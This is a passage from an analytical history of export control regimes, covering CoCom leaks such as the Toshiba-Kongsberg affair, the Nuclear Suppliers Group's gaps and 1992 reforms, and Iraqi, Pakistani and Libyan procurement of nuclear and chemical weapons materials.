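- 30 crystal pullers, which grow the silicon crystals from which chips are cut
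- 99 diffusion furnaces, which add the impurities that make the silicon work as a circuit
- 10 mask aligners, which position the circuit patterns
- 3 testers for finished circuits

The next year it illegally bought another 24 crystal pullers and 64 furnaces. The Pentagon credited the imported equipment with most of the significant progress in Soviet microelectronics. But the total of 2,500 includes equipment that needed no licence, so fewer than 2,500 pieces escaped CoCom's controls.

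Before 1980 the Soviet Union legally bought hundreds of tons of electronics-grade silicon, mainly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted sales, Soviet buyers obtained it through diverted shipments. The Pentagon did not say whether they got as much as before or whether they paid more.

Much of the evidence came from the Soviet side. *Hard Then, Harder Now* traces the Pentagon's analysis to documents code-named "Farewell", which came from a former engineer in Directorate T, the KGB's technology branch. The documents showed what Soviet industry most wanted, and the United States sometimes used this knowledge to supply sabotaged equipment and faulty designs. Internal Soviet records are good evidence of what the commission ordered and received, but weaker evidence of how much the technology helped, because Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their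 savings, as the Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged.

The Pentagon had reason to stress the losses because it wanted tighter controls, and it argued that the West was "subsidizing the Soviet military buildup". But it also reported that two-thirds of each year's requirements went unmet, and took this as a sign that Western export controls, industrial security and counterintelligence were having some effect. Its figures do not separate the effect of export controls from the effects of industrial security and counterintelligence.

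### The Toshiba and Kongsberg machines

CoCom's best-known leak began in 1980, when the Soviet trade organisation Tekmashimport approached Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading company with an office in Moscow. Tekmashimport wanted large computer-controlled milling machines for cutting ship propellers. Soviet officials had learned from John Walker, an American naval officer who spied for the KGB, that the US Navy could track their submarines by propeller noise, which smoother, more accurately shaped propellers would reduce.

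Wako Koeki found a seller, Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the Toshiba Corporation. Another Japanese company, C. Itoh, handled the export, and Kongsberg Trade, part of a Norwegian state-owned arms company, supplied the computers that guided the machines. The April 1981 order was for four MBP-110 machines costing $17.4 million, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba Kongsberg Case*. Each machine was two storeys high and could control nine axes at once, meaning the directions in which it moves or turns the tool or the metal. CoCom's rules allowed the sale of simpler machines with two axes.

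Toshiba Machine told the Japanese trade ministry that it was exporting a two-axis machine for an electric power utility in Leningrad. The model named on the application did not appear in the company's sales brochures, but the ministry's inspectors did not question the discrepancy, and nobody noticed that the company shipped a different machine. A Japanese newspaper later reported that a ministry official had written a memo suggesting how the company could avoid the rules. Kongsberg also gave false information to the Norwegian licensing authorities. Engineers from Japan and Norway then made six trips to the Soviet Union over eighteen months to install the machines, some of them at a naval shipyard.

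Toshiba Machine later sold four more machines, each with five axes, for $10.7 million. This time it left Kongsberg out and called them "drilling machines", and the ministry approved the export again, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

Most diverters hid the destination by shipping through other countries, but Toshiba Machine sent its machines straight to the Soviet Union under a false description. An official could have checked that description against the company's catalogue or by looking at the machines.

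There is good evidence that French companies sold similar machines before Toshiba Machine did. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, Toshiba Machine had turned down earlier Soviet requests and reconsidered after learning of the French sales. Some of its employees said that at a factory on the Baltic they had seen a "very twisted propeller" on a machine made by the French company Forest Line. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba*, the Toshiba Corporation publicised this while it was fighting to keep American sales worth $2.3 billion, so it had an interest in blaming someone else. But the French government in effect admitted the sales when it defended them by arguing that the machines were only "slightly above" CoCom's limits and that détente had been in fashion.

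Norwegian police reported that a Kongsberg subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union 140 computerised milling devices through other countries between 1974 and 1984, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Foreign Sales of Technology to Soviets Told*. The police also named Forest Line among several other European companies that had conspired to divert technology, according to the newspaper's *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*.

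In 1979 French and West German officials told the Office of Technology Assessment that commercial rivalry would help enforce the embargo, because firms would watch their foreign competitors for illegal sales. But when Toshiba Machine learned of a French competitor's sale, it took this as a reason to sell too instead of reporting it.

Accounts differ on how Western governments discovered the scheme. In the Japanese version, Wako Koeki's Moscow manager threatened in December 1985 to reveal the sales unless someone paid him, and wrote to CoCom when nobody did. The Christian Science Monitor reported that a former employee had written to the Japanese trade ministry. Pentagon officials said they had worked it out from a series of clues. Whichever account is right, Western governments apparently knew nothing of the sales until at least four years after the 1981 contract. The public learned of them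 in April 1987 from a Detroit newspaper.

Japan barred Toshiba Machine from trading with fourteen communist countries for a year and banned C. Itoh from exporting machine tools to the Soviet bloc for three months. Toshiba Corporation's chairman and president resigned. A Tokyo court later convicted Toshiba Machine and two of its executives, but only for supplying parts and software. The Los Angeles Times' *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case* explains that they escaped prosecution for selling the machines because a three-year time limit had expired before the arrests. Norway closed Kongsberg Trade, charged its manager and began reviewing every licence the parent company had received since 1970.

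The affair also exposed the weak legal basis of Japan's controls. In 1969 a Tokyo court had ruled that the trade ministry could restrict exports only for economic reasons, so its refusals based on CoCom's rules were unlawful. According to a paper by the Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm, the ministry carried on as before and exporters rarely objected. Japan gave the ministry clear authority only in 1987. It also raised the penalties, extended the time limit for prosecutions to five years and increased the ministry's licensing staff from 40 to 103.

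American politicians demanded harsher punishment, but the Reagan administration opposed the sanctions while Congress was debating them. Wrubel documents that it feared allies would retaliate or become less willing to take part in CoCom. This contradicts Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, which describes a punitive campaign by the White House. Large American companies that bought Toshiba parts also lobbied against the sanctions. President Reagan eventually signed a trade bill that contained sanctions against the firms.

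It is hard to say how much the machines helped Soviet submarines avoid detection. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up, roughly a thousand times the value of the two Toshiba contracts. Jesse Helms, a Republican senator, said that NATO specialists had once heard Soviet submarines from 200 miles away and could now hear them from only 10.

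There are several reasons to doubt that the Toshiba machines deserve all the credit:

- The Soviet Union already had French machines, and possibly many of the Norwegian devices.
- It had also made advances of its own in submarine design.
- American officials first thought that the nine-axis machines had made the submarine propellers. They later decided that these machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers, and that the five-axis machines from the second sale had made the submarine ones.
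- Japan disputed the American view of the damage.

In the CIA's *The Toshiba Case*, an insider recalls that many people in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information about the damage to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and submarine detection. Western machine tools very likely helped the Soviet Union make quieter propellers, but the evidence does not show how much of the improvement came from Toshiba's machines.

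### Sweden, Switzerland and Austria

Even if every member had enforced the controls perfectly, the Soviet bloc could still have obtained goods from Europe's neutral countries. Sweden and Switzerland cooperated informally with CoCom because neither wanted a sale to cause a serious confrontation with its members. Wrubel lists Austria as another direct source of controlled goods and describes all three countries as important routes for diverting goods from elsewhere. Richard Mueller, the West German diverter, had front companies in Austria and Switzerland, and the KGB had one of its largest groups of technology officers in Vienna.

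CoCom's main safeguard against diversion through third countries was a pair of documents from the importer's government. The first, issued before a controlled item shipped, certified that the item was coming to that country and would not be re-exported without the government's approval. The second confirmed that it had arrived. Austria and Sweden were outside CoCom, so for shipments to Vienna or Stockholm the safeguard worked only if their governments were willing to issue the documents and enforce them.

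The United States could also control re-exports, a power no other member claimed. Japan, for example, considered that its authority over goods ended when they left the country, although some Japanese exporters wrote resale restrictions into their contracts. A firm in a neutral country could therefore resell a Japanese machine with no American parts without a licence from either Japan or the United States.

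Neutral countries did sometimes help stop shipments. In late 1983 Mueller tried to send the Soviet Union seven large VAX computers made by the American company Digital Equipment. Soviet engineers wanted them for designing chips. Mueller had bought the computers for front companies in South Africa and West Germany. Swedish and West German authorities seized much of the shipment on its way east.

From 1985, American law allowed countries outside CoCom to import American technology on the same licensing terms as members if they adopted comparable controls. This appealed to neutral governments whose industries relied on American components, and it did not require them to join an alliance against the Soviet Union. By the time CoCom disbanded, Austria, Sweden and Switzerland were "cooperating countries", non-members that applied similar controls.

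## What the first nuclear supplier rules left uncovered

The first rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group left out dual-use goods, and their conditions applied only to the item sold, so a buyer was free to build a separate weapons plant. With gaps like these, a supplier regime can fail to stop dangerous sales even if every member obeys it. In the 1970s Pakistan bought parts for a uranium enrichment plant from West European firms. Toshiba Machine had to lie to its own government to sell milling machines to the Soviet Union, but these firms often had no need to lie because no rule covered what they were selling.

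### The guidelines published in 1978

The seven founders agreed on most of the text in November 1975, and the group had grown to fifteen members by the time it finished revising the text in September 1977. In January 1978 all fifteen governments wrote to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that they would follow the guidelines. The IAEA published the letters and the text that February in *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978). Belgium, Japan and Switzerland added that they did not yet have the laws needed to fully control technology transfers.

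The group's trigger list covered nuclear material, reactors and their main parts, heavy water and very pure graphite. It also covered plants for making fuel, enriching uranium, reprocessing used fuel and producing heavy water, along with equipment "especially designed or prepared" for most of these plants. Suppliers required safeguards on the item itself and attached the group's usual conditions on explosive use, physical protection and resale. The ban on explosive use included "peaceful" explosions like India's. For the most sensitive plants and materials, buyers also needed the original supplier's consent to pass them on.

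One clause, aimed at copying, required a country that imported an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant, or the know-how for one, to accept safeguards on any plant of the same type that it later built itself. The requirement applied to every such plant that started up within an agreed period of at least twenty years. Suppliers would presume that these plants used the imported technology, and the buyer could not dispute this.

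The rules on the initial sale of enrichment and reprocessing plants were much weaker. Suppliers were to "exercise restraint", which the guidelines did not define, and to encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. According to the National Security Archive, the United States had wanted to require suppliers to help run such plants, but other members objected strongly and the provision became voluntary. A buyer did have to agree not to enrich uranium above 20% in a supplied plant without the supplier's consent.

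George Vest, the American negotiator, reported to Kissinger that the guidelines closed many loopholes in earlier nuclear agreements. He also warned that they would not prevent a country from developing its own nuclear weapons capabilities.

### Inspecting one plant or the whole country

Suppose a country imports a reactor, then builds a second reactor and a reprocessing plant with its own engineers. Under the 1978 guidelines, inspectors could check the imported reactor and the plutonium it produced. They had no right to inspect the second reactor, or the reprocessing plant if it handled only the second reactor's fuel. Full-scope safeguards would have covered all three.

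Canada argued hardest for full-scope safeguards in 1975. Stewart writes that before the suppliers' meeting that September, British officials counted four of the seven governments in favour and thought two more would follow if France agreed. But France considered the idea "tantamount to imposing NPT [Non-Proliferation Treaty] obligations".

Britain had explored a compromise called "contamination", under which any plant that handled safeguarded material would come under safeguards. The French suggested that a traditional version of this principle, with safeguards on whatever an exported plant produced, would in practice achieve what Canada wanted. But it would not have done so in a country that kept its imported and home-built plants separate. No compromise satisfied everyone. Kissinger had included the substance of full-scope safeguards in his original proposals, but he did not want to drive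 France out of the group by insisting on them. Canada gave way.

President Carter's administration took up the cause again in 1977. That April, Britain and the Soviet Union jointly proposed an amendment requiring safeguards on a buyer's entire fuel cycle, and most delegations except the French supported it, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023), a summary of a British Foreign Office file. West Germany, like France an American ally, also opposed the idea. When the guidelines went to the IAEA, Poland and Czechoslovakia attached letters saying they would supply only countries with all their nuclear activity under safeguards. The Soviet Union wrote that it would keep pressing the other suppliers to agree to the same rule.

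### Thirteen years without a full meeting

The full group met in London on 20 and 21 September 1977 and did not meet again until March 1991. Even before the September meeting, France had wanted to stop meeting because it thought the group had achieved its objectives. The State Department (1977) rejected this view in a telegram to its Paris embassy on 15 September, arguing that the suppliers still needed to meet to interpret the guidelines and exchange views.

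Carter opposed reprocessing at home and abroad, and his administration had proposed a large international study, the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation, to look for ways of producing nuclear power with less risk of spreading weapons. Part of France's case was that this study made the suppliers' group redundant, as Brzezinski (1977) told Carter in *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Brzezinski)*. Brzezinski also reported that the United States believed it was close to a consensus on full-scope safeguards, but France and West Germany refused them again within days.

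The Soviet Union was threatening to leave for the opposite reason, because it thought France and West Germany had made the group hopeless. In an assessment sent out after the meeting, the State Department (1977) wrote that the United States had mainly wanted to keep the group from dissolving and to leave open the possibility of full-scope safeguards later. The Americans thought they had achieved both. France had agreed to another meeting during 1978 "as necessary", and the group had set up a working group that was due to report to it.

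The working group met in the early summer of 1978, but the full group did not. At the end of May, French officials told the British that they would not block an autumn meeting if the others wanted one, but that it would do more harm than good because developing countries would again suspect the suppliers of ganging up on them. A few weeks later France said it would oppose a meeting. (Stewart's text puts this in June 1977, but the French objection mentions the "published guidelines", so it must date from 1978.) West Germany made similar arguments, apparently after agreeing a common line with France. By then the United States was not inclined to press the point, according to *Pages 15-17 from FCO 661098* (2023), a summary of another Foreign Office file. The Americans proposed instead that each supplier make its own statement about research reactors and enrichment technology.

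The fear of looking like a cartel also explains why the guidelines became public. The State Department would have preferred to keep them secret until they included full-scope safeguards. But Congress, the Netherlands and Sweden disliked the secrecy, and outsiders may have imagined that the rules were stricter than they were. Joseph Nye, the administration's senior official for non-proliferation, saw a drawback in publishing the guidelines and admitting more members, which could make it easier for France to claim that the group's work was finished.

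Nye later told Stewart that the fuel-cycle study had put off the question of full-scope safeguards indefinitely. Stewart concludes that the Carter administration chose to pause the meetings because it had pushed France as far as it could. The British files from 1978 fit this conclusion better than the American documents from September 1977, which record an effort to keep the group going. Most likely, France, with West German support, wanted the meetings to end, and the United States resisted at first but gave up within a year.

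Other reasons to wait followed. The fuel-cycle study lasted into the early 1980s and found no technical fix for proliferation. Some governments also did not want suppliers to meet before the 1980 conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty, where export controls were already contentious.

### Pakistan and the unlisted inverters

Pakistan got its centrifuge designs by theft. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas at very high speed. According to a 1979 transcript published by the National Security Archive, the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for FDO, an Amsterdam firm developing centrifuges for the Dutch government. The work was connected with Urenco, a British, Dutch and West German enrichment company. Stewart writes that Khan passed Urenco designs to Pakistan in 1974 and returned home the next year to run its enrichment programme. Stop Wapenhandel, a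 Dutch campaign group against the arms trade, reports that Khan may have taken know-how from four centrifuge models.

No export rule could have stopped this. The guidelines' clause on copied plants did not apply, because it covered only technology that a supplier had transferred.

Pakistan still needed materials and components, including inverters, and Khan knew many of Urenco's suppliers. Inverters change the frequency of an electric current and so control the speed of a motor. Lifts and many factory machines use them, but a centrifuge needs one that produces an unusually high frequency. Inverters were not on the trigger list because they were not specially designed for nuclear use. British officials called such goods "grey area" items, and the suppliers had discussed them between 1975 and 1977 without agreeing any controls.

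The first warning came in 1975, when Pakistan approached Emerson, an American-owned firm in Britain, about inverters. Dutch officials mentioned the approach at a Urenco security meeting that October, a year before Stewart says Britain learned of the purchases. *Pages 185-186 from FCO 96/1077* (2023) explains that nobody acted because the model was unclassified, inverters had many other uses, and officials did not yet regard Pakistan as a proliferation risk.

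In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted inverters, supposedly for an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials had reason to suspect that they were for a centrifuge plant but could see no legal way to stop the sale, according to a British note attached to a memorandum by Locke (1978) in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. A German company called TEAM bought inverters for Pakistan. British law did not then control even equipment specially designed for centrifuges, as a minister admitted to Parliament (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 July 1978 vol 954 cc454-5W*, 1978).

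Early in 1978 Pakistan asked Emerson for more inverters. The British asked the State Department whether the trigger list covered them. Locke, a State Department official, replied that inverters might fall within the list's spirit if not its letter, and that the United States had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges. Emerson refused to give up its £1.25 million contract for twelve large inverters, according to *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023).

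British officials spent much of that year arguing about whether a ban was worthwhile. *Page 159 from FCO 372113* (2023) records the objections that inverters had many civil uses, that officials would need a great deal of information about each buyer, and that firms in several other countries made them. Pakistan also had similar inverters from the earlier contract and engineers trained to repair them. It knew enough about the design to have an ordinary electronics firm make more, according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023). The Foreign Office accepted that Pakistan already had the technology and that delay might be the best result available (*Pages 75-80 from FCO 372113*, 2023). In October 1978, three years after the first warning, the Department of Trade agreed to a ban, though it still doubted that the ban would work.

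A British ban on inverter exports would have been useless if Pakistan could order them elsewhere, and Emerson would have lost the sale. *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes how officials ranked other countries by their ability to make inverters. They believed that firms in the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland already made them, and that Canada, Japan, Australia, Austria, Sweden and Italy could. The note recommended approaching all of these governments at once except Australia's.

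That left ten governments to persuade, and Pakistan needed only one willing seller. If each government had had an independent 90% chance of stopping its own firms, the chance of all ten succeeding would have been only about 35% (0.9¹⁰).

In November 1978 the United States followed with its own appeal to twelve members of the suppliers' group, covering reprocessing equipment as well as inverters. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* includes the replies. The Netherlands was fully cooperative. Sweden worried about controlling goods that were not on the trigger list. A West German diplomat doubted that Pakistan had such plans and thought West German controls were more than adequate, although Pakistan had already bought much dual-use equipment in West Germany.

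By August 1981 the United States had sent about 300 of these appeals. They stopped a Swiss shipment of centrifuge rotors and a French shipment of bellows, another centrifuge part, though 1,000 bellows had already got through. West Germany stopped exporting inverters only after repeated requests. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that these efforts were not enough and that Pakistan might acquire the main parts it still lacked.

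Stewart argues that if the suppliers had kept meeting, they would probably have coordinated controls on such goods earlier. Locke's memorandum provides some support for this, since it mentions an American proposal to put "gray area" items on the group's agenda. But Britain also had its own reasons for approaching governments one at a time. The Soviet Union was a member of the group, and the Foreign Office feared that Moscow would use the information to draw Pakistan closer. France preferred informal approaches, and any change to the guidelines needed unanimous consent, including West Germany's. A meeting in 1978 might have started work on a dual-use list, but it would probably not have stopped Pakistan's inverter purchases any sooner.

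In 1981 Britain turned to another forum, the Zangger Committee, and proposed controls on centrifuge components. The committee had more members and drew its authority from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it was harder for developing countries to call it a club of nuclear haves. But its mandate covered only goods specially designed for nuclear use, and the controls it adopted were narrow. Some governments restricted dual-use goods on their own during the 1980s, but the range of goods they covered varied widely.

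### The French reprocessing plant

The guidelines permitted France to sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant, even though the plant was a listed item with obvious uses in a weapons programme. In March 1976 Kissinger asked the French foreign minister, Jean Sauvagnargues, to cancel or at least delay the sale. In his letter, which is in the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, he argued that Pakistan had no economic need for the plant and pointed out that a country could break even the best safeguards agreement if it decided this was in its interest.

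Sauvagnargues replied that the sale was consistent with the principles agreed in London and that he saw no reason not to sign that week. He had a good case, because France had tightened the safeguards on the plant and "restraint" did not oblige a supplier to refuse a particular buyer.

France later cancelled the sale under American pressure. Accounts of the date differ, perhaps because France avoided announcing its decision. Stewart says that France told Pakistan in March 1977, while the Wilson Center's documents date the cancellation to 1978. In September 1978, French officials assured the Americans that the deal was dead but refused to put this in writing, for fear of giving the Gaullist opposition an issue. General Zia, Pakistan's military ruler, wanted a public statement from the French.

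Pakistan then tried to finish the plant by itself and made enquiries in Rome, Tokyo and Madrid. In November 1978 two French engineers were still at the site, keeping their government informed. The plant remained an empty shell for decades.

Pressure was more likely to work on the sale of the plant than on sales of inverters. The plant had only one seller, which was a government's partner as well as a firm's, and it would take years to build. President Giscard d'Estaing was also worried about proliferation. But Khan had been working on enrichment since 1975, so Pakistan still had another route to a bomb when it lost the plant, and most of what that route required was not on the list.

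### What Iraq bought

Iraq exploited the same gap in the list in the late 1980s. In 1987 it bought part of H+H Metalform, a German maker of flow-forming machines, which shape metal into thin-walled tubes. This stake gave Iraq a way to buy from inside the European market. According to exportcontrols.info's *Iraq's Acquisition of Gas Centrifuge Technology*, the firm then supplied Iraq's missile and centrifuge programmes with equipment, components and expert help.

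Between late 1988 and mid-1989 Iraq signed most of the important contracts for Al Furat, a centrifuge project south of Baghdad. exportcontrols.info's *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks* lists the main purchases:

- flow-forming machines, for making the rotors
- furnaces for heat-treating metal
- specialised welding equipment
- computer-controlled machine tools of high accuracy
- materials for the rotors, which Iraq planned to make from maraging steel, a very strong alloy

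After General Hussein Kamel defected in 1995, Iraq handed over 17 tonnes of maraging steel and enough carbon fibre for more than 1,000 centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium*.

Full-scope safeguards would not have prevented any of this. Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and had already accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material, but it did not declare its weapons work. Before its inspections began in 1991, the IAEA had no hard information about a secret programme, only some years of speculation in the press. The inspectors' best evidence was a large cache of documents they found in September and October. Iraqi officials took most of the papers back by force, held them for about six hours, and removed some before returning the rest, according to an IAEA report reproduced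 by the Federation of American Scientists.

### The repairs of 1992

The suppliers met again in The Hague from 5 to 7 March 1991, after a working group in February. Stewart names the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main reason they began meeting again, but inspections in Iraq did not start until May, so the inspectors' findings can only have influenced the agreements that followed. Suspicion of Iraq and the Gulf War may have helped to bring the suppliers together. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the talks on dual-use goods, said that governments had known about the problem before the war, and that the war gave them the support to reach early agreement.

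France's change of policy was at least as important. By March 1991 it had told other governments that it was ready to accept full-scope safeguards and was reconsidering the treaty, which it joined in August 1992. By then the United States, West Germany and most other members had already adopted some version of the requirement, although British officials described its implementation as "patchy".

The group settled the main changes at a meeting in Warsaw that ended on 3 April 1992.

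| Subject | 1978 guidelines | From 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards in the buying country | On the item sold and what it produced | On all nuclear material and plants |
| Dual-use goods | No rule | A separate list and guidelines |
| Refused licences | No system of notices | Members notify one another |
| Full meetings | No schedule | At least one a year |
| Enrichment and reprocessing technology | "Restraint" | "Restraint" |

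The working group on dual-use goods needed only four meetings in nine months. Some nuclear-weapon states worried about their own supplies. Britain's Ministry of Defence, for example, feared that members might apply the new rules to exports to those states, making it harder to buy parts for British weapons. The agreed list covered inverters, flow-forming machines and maraging steel, so it was the reform that best matched what Pakistan and Iraq had bought. Notices of refused exports were slow at first, and members later moved them to a computer system.

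Stewart thinks the Nuclear Suppliers Group became a functional regime only with these changes. This is convincing as a judgement on the rules, because for thirteen years the group had no way to add goods to its list or warn members about a buyer, while two countries openly bought goods the rules did not cover. But the earlier group had some value. France and West Germany had accepted some limits on selling sensitive technology, and in 1978 Britain and the United States could appeal to governments that had already agreed on the purpose of the controls.

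The regime also remained incomplete after 1992. It did not prevent Khan's later sales of centrifuge technology to other countries. In 1994 members worried that Russia was breaking the full-scope rule by supplying India with enriched uranium and a power plant, and in 2008 the group exempted India from that rule. Members did not define restraint on enrichment and reprocessing until 2011, when they agreed not to transfer these technologies to any country that failed to meet a list of criteria. Under the new text, reprinted by EDAM (2012), a Turkish research centre, members should also show particular restraint toward a country if more than one member has reported refusing dual-use exports to buyers there.

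## Suppliers outside the group: chemical precursors and second-hand nuclear technology

The simplest kind of outside supplier is a state that has its own industry and has not joined the regime, such as India or China in the 1980s. A former buyer can also become an outside supplier once it learns to make the item, as Pakistan did with centrifuges. A firm in a member state is legally inside the regime because its government has agreed to control it, but if the government does not enforce its rules, a buyer can deal with that firm as easily as with one in a non-member state.

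An unpoliced firm increases the ungoverned share by raising the fraction of members' output that escapes control, while a non-member supplier increases it by lowering coverage. A buyer that becomes a seller also lowers coverage, but it does so years after the founders chose their members, often using technology that leaked to it earlier.

### Iraq's chemical purchases

In the 1970s Iraq could buy what it needed for chemical weapons fairly openly. UNMOVIC's *The Chemical Weapons Programme*, a history by the United Nations inspectors who worked in Iraq until 2003, describes an Iraqi institute with business contacts at some 30 foreign companies and organisations by the mid-1970s. When Iraq began large-scale production in 1981, during its war with Iran, the programme operated under the name State Establishment for Pesticide Production. The cover was plausible because making pesticides at the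 time required much the same equipment and raw materials, and Iraqi farmers needed pesticides. Iraqi officials signed contracts directly with foreign suppliers, who usually arranged the shipping. About 95% of the precursors came from abroad, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's procurement for its weapons of mass destruction programmes* (2005).

According to Zanders's *Chemical Weapons Proliferation* (1990), the Belgian subsidiary of Phillips Petroleum supplied Iraq with 500 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 1983, potentially enough for several hundred tonnes of mustard gas. Thiodiglycol is also used in photographic developer and ballpoint ink (GAO, *Arms Control*, 1991), and Belgium did not then control its export. The company stopped deliveries in 1984, before any Belgian controls were in force, when it learned that Iraq was using mustard gas. After the sale became public in 1986, a Belgian minister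 wrote that "T.D.G." stood for "tertiary diglycol", which was not on the control list and so needed no licence. The chemical sold was thiodiglycol, which had been on the list since 1984.

The controls that Western governments introduced from 1984 did hurt the programme. Iraq acknowledged as much to the inspectors, who found that it ran short of precursors and production equipment in the late 1980s and failed to buy fermenters for a biological weapons plant. It responded in several ways:

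- It moved most of its buying to companies and subsidiaries in countries that had no controls or had not fully applied them.
- It used brokers with offices in third countries, who obtained false end-user certificates, the documents that name a buyer and promise what the goods are for. Freight companies then took the goods to a neighbouring country, and an Iraqi firm collected them.
- It bought more than it needed at the time, in case supplies became harder to get.
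- It tried to buy foreign companies outright, according to UNMOVIC's *Iraq's Procurement Activities*.

Iraq obtained more than 1,000 tonnes of precursors through the brokers, including several hundred tonnes with a single false certificate. Every extra broker and bank account raised the price.

The production figures suggest that Iraq could cope with higher prices and shortages. Iraq told the inspectors that it had made about 3,850 tonnes of chemical agents between 1981 and 1991, and UNMOVIC's *Overview of the chemical weapon programme of Iraq* (2006) puts output up to the end of 1984 at "hundreds of tons". Even if output by then had reached 999 tonnes, Iraq made nearly three-quarters of the total after the first export controls. It also had more than 3,000 tonnes of precursors left for inspectors to destroy after the 1991 war. The inspectors could not fully verify the totals, because Iraq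 said it had destroyed many of the records. The figures also do not show how much more Iraq would have made without the controls.

The Australia Group's members reached a similar judgement at the time. NonPro Archive's *Pages 14-15 from FCO 8-6807* (2023) summarises a British record of a meeting in Paris, evidently the one in September 1987, which Switzerland attended for the first time. Officials agreed that controls had raised costs and slowed programmes, but that Iraq's capability was still growing and Iran was buying extensively. They had closed some leaks and expected others to be hard to stop.

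The inspectors deliberately left the names of supplier countries out of their published accounts. According to figures from Iraq's own declarations, which became public in 2003, the suppliers included a trading firm in Singapore (about 4,500 tonnes of precursors), the Netherlands (4,300), Egypt (2,400), India (2,300) and West Germany (1,000). Singapore, Egypt and India, all outside the Australia Group, accounted for nearly two-thirds of these sales. This share is an imperfect measure of the group's coverage, because some of the sales came before the group was formed in 1985 and a trader in Singapore could have been reselling chemicals made in a member state.

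Member governments rarely punished the firms they caught. By the end of 1986 West Germany was investigating twelve, but it dropped the charges because the firms had broken no law. According to Zanders, between 1984 and early 1990 prosecutors in the group's member states won only one case, against Melchemie, a small trading firm in Arnhem. Dutch officials had raided the firm and found proof that it had shipped listed chemicals to Iraq, and a court fined it 100,000 guilders. In 2005 a court in The Hague sentenced Frans van Anraat, a Dutch businessman who had sold Iraq large quantities of thiodiglycol in the 1980s, to fifteen years in prison for complicity in war crimes.

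### The plant at Rabta

Firms in member states did most of the work on Libya's chemical weapons plant at Rabta, south-west of Tripoli. The West German company Imhausen-Chemie led the project. Salzgitter, owned by the West German government, supplied the plans, and 45 of its engineers worked on the design.

Imhausen claimed to be building a pharmaceutical factory in Hong Kong. According to NTI's *Libya Chemical Facilities*, the company placed the orders through its trading firm there, Pen Tsao, and the equipment travelled through Hong Kong and Singapore to Libya. Other German suppliers later said they had believed the Hong Kong story. This routing was easier because many West German licensing rules applied only to exports to sensitive countries. Belgium, another transit point, required no authorisation for chemicals passing through. Shippers there could validly enter "Destination sea" on the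 documents, and customs officers physically checked no more than 2% of shipments.

The West German government had plenty of warning. Helms (1989), in *Warnings of West German Involvement in Libya's Poison Gas Complex*, counted 24 reports on Libyan chemical weapons from West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, between April 1980 and January 1989. A message from the West German embassy in Moscow named Imhausen and mentioned that a state-owned firm was involved. The chronology that Helms put into the congressional record dates the message to July 1984 but lists it after an entry for December 1984, so it may belong to July 1985. The United States sent seven increasingly urgent diplomatic notes. Chancellor Helmut Kohl received his first intelligence briefing on the affair in October 1988, and it reached the front page of the New York Times on 1 January 1989.

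Helms thought officials had kept quiet because they knew their superiors did not want to hear accusations against exporters. Zanders suggests that the government may also have hesitated over Rabta because of an earlier BND assessment. For more than five years the BND had believed that Libya was making mustard gas with German equipment at a different site, Abu Kammash, and it withdrew that assessment only in October 1988. American credibility was also poor, because the United States had bombed Tripoli in 1986 and had made other claims about chemical weapons that it could not prove. But doubts about the intelligence do not explain why the government failed to look more closely at a company that several sources had named.

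By March 1990 American military intelligence believed Rabta had produced up to 30 tonnes of mustard gas. The BND thought the Libyans were using makeshift methods that corroded the equipment, and it doubted they could make nerve agents there. When Libya joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2004, it declared about 25 tonnes of mustard gas, close to the American estimate but less than 1% of what Iraq had made.

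Imhausen's former head, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, received a five-year prison sentence in 1990. A court sentenced three more Germans in 1991, while twelve other cases were pending, according to the Los Angeles Times' *3 Germans Sentenced in Libya Poison Gas Case*.

Germany then rebuilt its export controls. The federal government, the Bundesregierung (1992), described the changes in a report to parliament:

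- Courts could impose up to fifteen years in prison for the worst offences, with a minimum of two years, which ruled out a suspended sentence.
- The law also covered German technicians who helped to develop chemical, biological or nuclear weapons abroad.
- A named director or partner in each exporting firm became personally responsible for its compliance.
- Customs investigators could, with a judge's order, intercept letters and telephone calls once there were signs that someone was planning an offence.
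- The state could confiscate all the proceeds of an illegal export instead of only the profit.

Before the reform, the licensing office had about 70 people, few of them with technical training, to handle some 80,000 applications a year. Each official had to decide more than 1,100 a year, or about five every working day. By early 1992 the staff had grown to 228, which reduced the load to about 350 applications each. Inspections of exporting firms rose from 405 in 1989 to 1,051 in 1991.

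The government admitted that these measures would work only if every important exporting country applied similar standards. It had already rushed in some rules because goods that other countries had failed to stop were about to leave through Frankfurt airport, including British parts for an Iraqi "supergun" and American parts for a Libyan missile. *Germany's Export Control Law in the New Millennium* (Rietz, 2002) includes a warning from a lawyer who defended some of the exporters that a dishonest seller who wants to supply Iran can still declare that the goods are staying in Turkey, a NATO member, and easily get a licence.

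### Chemicals for Syria and Iran

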